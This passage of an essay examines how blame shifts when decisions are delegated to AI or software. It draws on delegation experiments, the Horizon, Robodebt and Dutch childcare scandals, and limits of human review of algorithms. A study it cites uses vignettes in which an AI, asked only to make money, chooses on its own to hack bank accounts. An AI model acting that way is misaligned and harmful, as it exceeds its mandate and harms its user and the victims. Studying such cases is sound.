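However, the effect is small. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person facing the real decision would rate AI higher than one facing the hypothetical decision about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Even the higher average is below the middle of the scale. The effect could also have a more innocent explanation, since participants may have reasoned that researchers would not let a bad AI give away real money, much as the officer assumes that her agency tested its software. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by keeping the money real and varying how painful the choice is. Higher ratings of the AI when the choice was more painful would be better evidence of a motive.

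In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) used a donation task in which people had nothing to gain financially from delegating. The task was a dictator game, in which one person divides money, here $10, with another who has no say. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave away significantly less money. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it. A control version replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program under the same rules, to isolate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility.

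Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did might have planned to keep more money anyway. But people with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve it than selfish people were. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people have more guilt to avoid when they keep the money. Passing on a payment code takes no expertise, so if ChatGPT served as an excuse in this game, it could do so without seeming wiser than the person using it.

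Delegating to machines can make people more selfish, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them less selfish in a game where group members had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. One possible reason is that delegating lets people commit to a generous plan before they are tempted to abandon it.

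### Blame from other people

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a summary of research at MIT, describes scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which someone makes a decision that looks racially biased. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed to the decision. Advice from another person had about the same effect.

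Participants also expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields, yet they excused people for using them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI reduces blame because it seems expert. Merely having someone or something else involved may be enough to reduce it.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants in the United Kingdom and the United States read about an AI and a user whose interaction ended with stolen money, and rated each one's blame from 0 to 100. The two ratings did not have to add up to 100. In some versions, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking:

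| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

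People still blamed the user as the AI became more autonomous, but much less than when the user had ordered the crime. Autonomy doesn't account for this whole drop, because a user who asks for money hasn't asked for a crime and would deserve less blame even if her assistant were human. The second and third rows give better evidence, because the user didn't ask for a crime in either story. The AI's additional autonomy made almost no difference there to how much blame anyone received.

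The reversed roles show a separate tendency to blame humans more than AI for the same act. A human who chose hacking got 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI. For giving the vague instruction, a human got 50 and an AI got 26. So participants were willing to blame software, even though some philosophers say it can't be blameworthy.

Vague instructions were associated with more cheating in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, and with less blame in Carro and Lagnado's stories. But Carro and Lagnado's readers had no reason to suspect that the user hoped for a crime. If they had learned that she chose a vague goal because she expected the AI to break the law, they might have blamed her almost as much as if she had ordered the crime.

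Adding other parties also changed the ratings. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests, participants treated the developer as a major cause of the theft and the user as less of one, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another version, the AI was described as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28, even though she had again asked only for money. The two groups of participants came from separate experiments, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop. An agency might similarly receive less blame if it accurately described its software as several modules from different suppliers.

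### When people take more responsibility alongside AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that a person who works with an AI gets more blame than one who works with a human colleague, contrary to what the evidence so far would suggest. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. One team member was a person, and the other was either an AI or another person. The story did not show which of them had made the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale of 0 to 100.

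In the first experiment, people imagined being on the team and gave themselves 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. In the second, people judged somebody else, who got about 65 points with an AI teammate and between 51 and 54 with a human one. The gap was about the same whether the mistake was a serious one, falsified financial information, or a filing error. Across all the experiments, the gap ranged from 7 to 14 points.

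Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their hypotheses in advance, but four similar results are unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that people see the AI as having less autonomy and so assume that the human could have questioned or overruled it. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for slightly less than half of the gap. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because participants rated autonomy and responsibility on similar scales with the same two team members at the ends. Someone inclined to favour one end could have done so on both scales.

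On average, people gave the AI between 35 and 52 of the 100 points, though someone who shared the philosophers' view that software can't be blameworthy might have given them all to the human. Opinions varied much more about the AI than about the colleague, with whom many people split the points almost evenly. The average therefore combines conflicting views on whether an AI can share responsibility at all.

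In the last experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues, people took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human, but in both cases they assigned themselves less than they assigned a stranger called Jo. With an AI teammate, they gave themselves 56 points and Jo 64. With a human teammate, the figures were 45 and 55. Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect of an AI teammate is strong enough to overcome people's habit of protecting themselves, but these results support a more limited conclusion, since the gap between self and stranger remained.

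People who accept responsibility for an automated system may still not act on it. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes two studies of self-driving cars. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for the car, but feeling more in control did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over in an emergency. Those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the road.

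### How the results fit together

The MIT scenarios and the loan experiments seem to disagree because they made different comparisons. The MIT researchers compared someone who used an AI with someone who did not, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. A loan officer who works with an AI bears more responsibility (65 points) than one who works with a human colleague (51 points), but less than one who works alone and has nobody to share it with.

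A person who gets a larger share of the responsibility can still get less blame if there is less blame in total. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, found the effect described in its title. Suppose, with invented numbers, that discrimination by two employees produces 100 units of outrage, split equally, so each gets 50. If the same discrimination by an employee and an AI produces only 70 units, and the employee gets 65% of it, she gets about 46. The loan experiments had people divide responsibility, so they cannot show whether the total shrank.

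Most of the remaining differences make sense if people blame whoever seems to have had the choice. They blamed the user who ordered the hacking and the AI that came up with it. When a story about a bank loan did not say who had made the mistake, they tended to blame the human, whom they saw as freer to act. Hüholt and Szech also cite a 2021 experiment in which people punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome when the task had been delegated to a machine instead of a person. This also fits, because someone who hands over a whole task seems to have less choice about the result than someone who works on it alongside an AI.

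This explanation doesn't account for every finding. Hüholt and Szech mention another study that found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams with a computer. But the explanation does predict that the claimant at the benefits office will probably blame the officer if he hears that she reviewed his case, and should blame her less if he also hears that she had three minutes and could not refuse. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse when people read that the human had to follow a fixed procedure.

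Delegating to software can also make a person feel less responsible while increasing the blame she receives. The donation study gives some reason to expect that the officer will feel less responsible when she leaves a decision to software, and the loan experiments suggest that other people will expect more of her than if she had worked with a colleague. She may be careless because she feels protected from blame, and then be blamed anyway.

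How expert the AI seemed may matter less than these other factors. Participants in the MIT scenarios expected the AI to have poor accuracy and still excused the decision-maker, and in the dictator game ChatGPT only passed on a code. None of these experiments varied how expert the AI seemed while keeping the harmful decision the same, so none directly tested whether perceived expertise reduces blame from observers.

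### Small stakes and imaginary cases

Participants could gain 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls and at most $10 in the dictator game. These small stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may cheat more readily over a few cents because it hardly matters, or they may feel too little guilt to need a machine to relieve it. The donations were more serious, since they could affect whether a child lived, but participants never met the children or learned what happened to them.

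The observers in these studies judged only imaginary cases, with no angry claimant in front of them and no power to dismiss anyone. They also had information that is hard to get in real life. Carro and Lagnado's readers knew exactly what the user had asked for and what the AI had chosen, but the man with the fraud letter knows only who signed it.

In Hüholt and Szech's study, 26% of people said they would delegate a hypothetical donation to an AI, and 21% said they would delegate it to another person. When the donation was real, 30% delegated it to the AI and 16% to the person. More people chose the AI in both cases, but the gap was 5 percentage points when the donation was hypothetical and 14 when it was real. Vignettes about blame may therefore predict the direction of an effect fairly well but not its size.

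Fewer studies in this area measure real decisions by observers. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes economic games in which a language model sometimes made a partner's decisions. Participants were about as generous when the partner had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of generosity, so they did not detectably punish delegating. But the games did not involve harms such as losing rent money, and people may see delegation differently once it has harmed them.

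Each of these experiments also covers only a short episode, whereas the officer signs letters every day, and whatever she felt about the first one may have worn off by the hundredth. She also has colleagues who do the same, a manager who expects it, and a form that already lists the software's recommendation above the space for her signature. These could make it easier for her to stop feeling responsible than it was for a participant choosing between two charities. But she may also have to take calls from claimants, and a few of those might make her feel more responsible than any participant did.

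## What three public scandals show about trust and blame

Experiments on delegation last an hour or so and cost participants a few dollars at most. Three public scandals over automated accusations went on for years and ruined thousands of people, and the inquiries that followed could read emails and legal advice and question the officials involved. In each scandal a public body relied on a computer's output to accuse people of theft or of owing money. Only the Dutch one involved AI, and only in part:

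| Case | What the software did | How far it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Post Office Horizon, United Kingdom | Kept the accounts of post office branches | Not AI, but ordinary accounting software with programming errors |
| Robodebt, Australia | Divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight | Not AI, but a fixed rule that anyone could apply on paper |
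| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Scored applications for the risk of error or fraud | Partly AI, since the scores came from a model that learned from past cases |

Cases involving ordinary software can show how officials, lawyers and judges treat a computer's output when someone with a lot to lose says it is wrong, though they don't test Matthias's claim that nobody can predict a learning machine.

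### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The technology company Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which the Post Office began installing in 1999. Postmasters ran most branches under contracts that the Post Office interpreted as making them liable for missing money. If Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the postmaster. In England and Wales it could also prosecute, so it was the supposed victim, investigator and prosecutor in the same case. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands liable for losses that never happened.

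Courts believed Horizon partly because, from 2000, the law required them to start by assuming that computer records were reliable. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer record into a criminal trial only if the side relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse of the computer had made the record wrong. That side also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the record.

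The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69. It argued that most errors come from people typing in wrong data, which the section did little to catch, and that complex systems were becoming hard to certify. A party might also need a record from someone else's computer and have no way to vouch for it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, effective April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

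That left an older common-law presumption that a mechanical instrument was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges had applied it to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. A traffic light has few ways to fail, and everyone at the junction can see when it does. But Horizon could be right for nearly every branch and wrong for one, and the only person who noticed the error was the one under suspicion.

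Under the presumption, a defendant needs only some evidence that the computer may have gone wrong, and the prosecution must then prove that it was reliable. But Fujitsu held the error records. A postmaster who asked for them could expect to be told that she had not identified a particular fault, which she could not do without the records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more information about Horizon before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

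Section 69 might not have saved her. The test was not very demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and somebody at Fujitsu would probably have vouched for Horizon. But the prosecution would have had to address reliability in every case instead of waiting for a shopkeeper to raise it.

#### How a reliable system can accuse innocent people

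Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software shows a false shortfall one time in 5,000. (These figures are invented.) The software would be right 99.98% of the time and would still produce about 29 false shortfalls a year. As with the "95% accurate" fraud software, a court needs to know what share of the shortfalls that reach it are real. If postmasters rarely steal, the 29 false ones could be a large part of the total.

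The Post Office's handling of complaints made that share hard to discover. To anyone who assumes that a shortfall means theft, a postmaster who blames the software looks like a thief making excuses. A single denial is weak evidence, since guilty people deny things too. Similar denials from hundreds of unconnected branches would be much stronger evidence, but only someone with access to all the files could see the pattern. Helpline staff often told postmasters that nobody else was having the problem.

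#### What the staff knew

Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show gains and losses that didn't exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version, which branches used until 2010, could make such errors. It found that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office did know this about the version that replaced it. The difference matters because letting a prosecution go ahead while knowing about the errors is much worse than culpable ignorance, which may be all that someone who should have known is guilty of. The Inquiry has left the supporting evidence for a later volume, but it did conclude that throughout the life of the first version the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

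Post Office and Fujitsu staff met in 2010 and discussed a bug that made branch accounts disagree with the central ones, according to a note that came out in later litigation. The note included a warning that if the bug became widely known, branches could lose confidence in Horizon and cite the bug to dispute other shortfalls. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* reports from the inquiry's hearings that prosecution witnesses changed their statements when the Post Office prompted them and that lawyers hid evidence that would have undermined trials.

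In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main technical witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped prosecuting postmasters on Horizon data that autumn, but it did not tell the people it had already convicted about the witness's failure. It went on defending Horizon until about 555 postmasters took it to the High Court and won in 2019, when the judge compared its position to maintaining that the earth is flat.

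Someone could have stopped the scandal at many points. A Fujitsu engineer could have insisted on telling the courts about a bug, a Post Office lawyer could have disclosed the error records, and the board could have reopened old cases after Clarke's advice. No one needed to understand the whole system to do any of this.

#### Who has answered for Horizon

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024. By July 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 claimants, according to The Independent's *First tranche of final report from Horizon scandal inquiry to be published*. Williams put the number of eligible claimants at about 10,000 and expected it to rise. He recommended a permanent public body to compensate people wronged by the state, so that each scandal would not need its own schemes.

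Individuals have been slower to face consequences. The volume that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published in July 2025 does not say who was at fault, and such an inquiry may not decide criminal or civil liability anyway. In November 2026 the inquiry had still not published the remaining volumes, because people it criticises must first have a chance to respond. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, relaying the BBC, reports that the final report should appear early in 2027.

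Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that the police have interviewed 12 of their 15 main suspects and are also waiting for the inquiry's conclusions, which they will assess before setting out a timetable. They had hoped to give prosecutors their files by late 2027 or early 2028, but said this would take 210 investigators, and they had 135. In May 2026, when they had 111, they warned of a delay of up to five years, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Some of the prosecutions based on Horizon were more than twenty years ago, so witnesses and suspects may die before any trial.

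Some individuals have faced smaller consequences. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost the honour she had received for her work there. A former head of its legal department faces a disciplinary council, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026).

The presumption still applied after the convictions were overturned, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every device, a routine drink-driving case might need a software expert, so the ministry suggested excluding evidence such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings from any new rule. Branch accounts are different because the software calculates the figure that the court relies on.

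### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight, and how much someone gets depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records, however, show only what an employer paid them over a longer period, often a year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, used an automated process that spread the yearly total evenly across 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported, the department asked them to explain the difference, and demanded money back if they could not.

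Take someone who earns $2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 on benefits with no income. She reports an income of zero while on benefits, which is correct. The tax office records $26,000 for the year, and 26,000 / 26 is 1,000, so averaging assigns her $1,000 of income in every fortnight. Now suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the full benefit is $550 and that she loses 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. With an income of $y$ she should receive

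$$B(y) = \max\bigl(0,\; 550 - 0.5 \times \max(0,\; y - 100)\bigr)$$

With no income, this gives $550, which is what she received. With the average income of $1,000, it gives $100. The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and would demand $5,850, although she owed nothing. The average is also $1,000 too low for the fortnights when she worked, but she received no benefits then, so those errors do not cancel the others.

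The rule would be exact for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. It was most accurate for people with steady wages and least accurate for those who moved in and out of work, as people who claim unemployment benefits often do. Simple arithmetic would have shown this without a track record.

The woman in the example could clear herself with payslips, if she still had them. But the scheme went back to the tax year 2010–11, so people sometimes had to find records five or more years old. Before 2015, a compliance officer usually contacted the employer. As with Horizon, the accused person had to disprove a figure using records she might no longer have, or might never have had.

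ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'* gives the totals as $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

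#### The legal advice

Officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and stated that the method for assessing income would not change.

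The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces how this happened. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for the plan at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that a revised version would not use averaging. He then removed the references to averaging from the document. The projected savings of about $1 billion still depended on averaging, because checking hundreds of thousands of cases by hand would have cost far more.

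The Commission thought Withnell had most likely been worn down by his superior's demands and chosen a quieter life, a motive that has little to do with faith in computers. Witnesses said she bullied her staff and did not want to hear bad news, and that others treated the division as a place where careers ended. The Commission also found that nobody senior in the division understood the law on fortnightly income well enough.

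Both inquiries concluded that two of the officials who designed the scheme were sincere. Compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when a full investigation had failed to establish someone's income. The designers thought that applying it to people who did not reply to a letter was the same in principle. The arithmetic was the same, but they were mistaken because nobody had first looked for the facts.

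#### Checks that reassured people

Complaints in the press led the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, to open an inquiry in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Social Services officials did not mention the 2014 advice at their first meeting with his staff. When they later handed it over, they attached new advice supporting the scheme and falsely claimed that the plan had changed since 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law, and anyone who doubted its legality after that would have had to disagree with him as well.

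The tribunal that heard benefit appeals was a better check, but it failed in a different way. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The people who had appealed won, but the department kept raising debts against everyone else, so the tribunal worked as an accountability sink. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised in September that it was unlawful.

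#### Who has answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reconsidered after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because it had compelled witnesses to answer and a criminal court could not use their key admissions. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) quotes the Greens' complaint that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free". In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission had found that 12 current and former officials broke the public service code of conduct, but only those still in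 government jobs faced penalties such as fines and demotion.

Victims have had more success getting money. The government cancelled the debts and refunded what people had paid, then paid some $112 million in compensation in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), which works out at $3,800 each on average. The affair has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, well over twice what it had hoped to save.

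### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks the claim later. From about 2005 to 2019 it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than any mistake could justify. Some lost their homes. Much of the damage came from the law and from officials' own decisions, although people often cite the case as an example of the harm an algorithm can do.

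Until October 2019, both the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €9,000, and the parent can document payments of only €11,800, perhaps because she lost a receipt. She is €200 short. A proportionate rule would take back 200/12,000 of the allowance, or €150. Under the rule the authority applied, she would have to repay all €9,000.

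When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the allowance of every family that used it before looking at the individual cases. In the best-known investigation, in Eindhoven, about 300 families lost their allowance this way. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments they could afford.

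The risk-scoring model, which the authority introduced in 2013, selected the applications with the highest scores for manual review by an official. It learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and for a time it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials doing the reviews received no explanation of why a score was high. They were in much the same position as the benefits officer with her red marker, and equally exposed to automation bias.

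One can separate the parts by writing a parent's expected loss as a product:

$$P(\text{check}) \times P(\text{something missing} \mid \text{check}) \times \text{amount reclaimed}$$

The model affected who got checked, and the law set how much they lost if something was missing. As an invented example, suppose the model doubles a foreign parent's chance of a check from 2% to 4%, and half of all checks find something missing. Her expected loss rises from €90 to €180 under the all-or-nothing rule, but from €1.50 to €3 under the proportionate rule. The model doubles her expected loss, while the all-or-nothing rule makes it sixty times larger. The model is still to blame for making foreign parents bear more of the loss than Dutch ones, which would have been unfair even under a more lenient law. But switching it off would not have helped the families in Eindhoven, because investigators found them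 by looking at their agency.

#### Warnings and resignations

The tax authority had clear warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman criticised its handling of the same case that year. The authority did not act on Palmen's advice, and her memo became public only in 2020.

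In December 2019 Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned. A year later a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. In January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, stayed on as caretaker, won the election that March and led the next government. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as leader of the Labour Party.

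No official went on trial. The public prosecutor decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority, as an arm of the state, was immune from prosecution. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality and €3.7 million in 2022 for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Because one public body was paying another, the fines cost neither taxpayers nor managers anything. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

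### Sincere belief and belief against the evidence

Each institution contained both people who believed in the system and people who had reason not to. The jurors who convicted postmasters were probably sincere. They heard that Horizon was reliable and had no way to test it. They faced Goldman's novice problem with most of the useful evidence withheld. Their belief is the clearest example in the three cases of people trusting a computer because it seemed expert.

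Admiration for software explains less in the other two cases. The designers of Robodebt trusted a rule of thumb that they had used for years, and the ministers who approved the scheme trusted other departments to have checked it. Dutch officials seem to have acted more from suspicion of parents, after a scandal over foreign gangs claiming benefits, than from respect for the model's judgement. If perceived expertise mattered in these cases, much of it was that of people and procedures rather than software. A finance department's summary or an Ombudsman's report can be as persuasive as a computer-generated score, and a reader may know just as little about how often it is wrong.

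The Post Office kept up its claims longest, and against the strongest evidence. Each new conviction made an admission more damaging, because conceding one bug in 2010 would have raised doubts about hundreds of earlier cases. An organisation with ten years of prosecutions behind it has a far stronger motive to think well of its software than Hüholt and Szech's participants, who had only a $7 donation at stake. This is speculation about what people at the Post Office believed. Some may have persuaded themselves that the software was reliable, and others may have known the truth and lied.

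The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* reports that Vennells told the inquiry she had been "too trusting". Whether this excuses her depends on what information reached her and when, which the remaining volumes should help to settle. Trusting one's staff is a fair excuse for missing a fault they concealed, but the excuse gets weaker each time a postmaster, journalist or member of parliament reports the same fault from outside.

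### What the cases mean for the two views of responsibility

None of the three scandals is a responsibility gap in the strict sense, where harm happens although everyone took proper care. Fujitsu staff knew about the bugs, lawyers had warned about averaging, and Palmen had written her memo. People hid or ignored this information, as critics of the gap would expect. The postmasters also fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than the Uber safety driver does, because they took the blame for software they had no control over and, unlike her, had not neglected their job.

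These scandals are weaker evidence against the responsibility gap than they seem. Cases become famous scandals partly because somebody finds an incriminating document, so a collection of scandals will include few harms where no such document existed. Two of the three systems were also too simple for Matthias's argument to apply. The Dutch case would be a better test if the model had been the main cause of the damage.

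The findings about Morrison come closest to describing a responsibility gap. The Royal Commission judged him harshly because the February briefing had said that new legislation was needed, and he did not ask why the March proposal no longer said so. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, noting that his portfolio alone had 51 proposals in that budget and that the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, working mainly from Department of Finance summaries. It reasoned that if he had asked, he would probably have been told that Social Services now understood the law better, and he could hardly have been at fault for accepting that answer.

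So a minister, like the benefits officer, had too many files, and asking would probably not have changed what he did. But his question would have forced a named official either to put the false answer in writing or to reconsider. Asking can therefore be worthwhile even when the person who asks is likely to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made a similar point about procedure when it said that the most effective safeguard was to attach an independent lawyer's written opinion to the proposal.

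If ministers can't check what they approve, and the officials they rely on sincerely misread the law, a scheme like Robodebt could become policy without anyone lying. The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes a judge in the class action who thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but who saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought a massive "stuff-up" was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. If he was right, many people are a little to blame and nobody's share is large enough to match the harm, which is roughly the situation Danaher worried about.

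The cases also show that getting an explanation and punishing someone can conflict. Australians now know in detail who told whom that averaging had been dropped, largely because the anti-corruption body could compel witnesses to answer. But because the answers were compelled, a criminal court could not use the witnesses' admissions. A woman who paid a false debt of $5,850 may care more about the explanation or more about a trial, but by the time the evidence came out, she had little prospect of getting both.

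## Whether human review and law make someone answerable

At the benefits office, a named officer already approves every automated decision. The officer's signature did not protect the man, though it gave the agency someone to blame. People often propose the same arrangement after a scandal like Robodebt, so that an official will catch the system's mistakes and answer for any she lets through.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

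In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that deal with human review. Some restrict only fully automated decisions. Others emphasise that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm's advice. Seven call for "meaningful" review, but none defines the word precisely. Green argues that these policies rest on the assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research contradicts this.

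Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. US judges have often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. In some places they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

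Some evidence, however, suggests that human reviewers can correct a system's errors. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the errors made by software that scores reports of child neglect and abuse. Perhaps they knew things about the families that the score left out.

Even when good reviewers check every flag, most of the agency's letters may still be wrong. Suppose officers review all 670 flags in the invented example, of which 180 are right. They clear half of the 490 honest claimants and mistakenly clear one in ten of the fraudsters. The agency then sends letters to 162 fraudsters and 245 honest people, so about 40% of the letters are right, up from 27% without review. For 90% to be right, the officers would have to clear 472 of the honest claimants while still catching the same 162 fraudsters.

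Green's other objection is that review makes bad systems acceptable. Few agencies would openly let software stop people's rent money if it was wrong about most of the people it flagged, but an agency can adopt the same software more easily by promising that an officer will look at every case. Green cites the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, which allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. Review also moves blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who signed the decision, which puts her in Elish's moral crumple zone.

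To detect empty review, some regulators check how often reviewers disagree with the system, and treat the decisions as fully automated if they almost never do. When the software is accurate, this can push reviewers to overrule correct flags. If 97 of 100 flags are right and an officer overrules ten of the 100 to look independent, at least seven of those reversals are wrong. High agreement can mean that the software is accurate or that the officer has stopped reading the files. An agency could find out which by adding a few files with known errors to her pile, much as airports test security staff by adding fake weapons to X-ray images.

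Green would keep human review, but he wants an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that its reviewers improve the results, and to get public approval before it starts. The manager would then have to answer for the choice that Himmelreich thought the manager controlled. Robodebt is a warning about relying on approval, because a cabinet committee approved a proposal after an official had removed any mention of its main problem. Under Green's plan, outsiders could also read the justification and at least ask what was missing.

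### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human review can agree that a signature alone is worth little. According to Green, European data protection regulators say that review must not be "just a token gesture". They also say that reviewers need the competence and authority to change a decision and should consider all the relevant information. This guidance and the experiments on reliance suggest that a useful reviewer needs enough time, the right information, real authority to refuse and feedback on her past decisions.

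The information the benefits officer needs would include the share of flags that turn out to be correct and some evidence that the software hasn't already used, such as payslips or a call to the claimant. Without that evidence, she can only guess whether a particular flag is wrong. Her authority to refuse has to be practical as well as formal, so refusing can't mean spending an hour filling in forms. She would get feedback from investigations of a random sample of her decisions, including those where she cleared the claimant.

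Green replies that judges already have plenty of authority and still overrule algorithms badly. This is a good objection to relying on authority alone. But a judge learns whether people return to court only if she releases them before trial, so her experience could make her too strict without her noticing. Reviewers who had everything on the list might do much better. An agency that counts on this should first test it on its own staff, as Green's proposal would require.

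### More decisions than anyone can check

Time may be the hardest of these to provide. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider companies where AI agents write changes to software. Automated tests check each change, and a developer then has to approve it. Romanchuk and Bondar say a person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the one who makes it. She has capacity if she can understand the decision well enough, in the time available, to answer for it. A decision $D$ falls into a responsibility vacuum if it takes effect and no one, $E$, has both:

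$$\mathrm{Occurred}(D)\;\wedge\;\neg\exists E\,\bigl(\mathrm{Authority}(E,D)\wedge\mathrm{Capacity}(E,D)\bigr)$$

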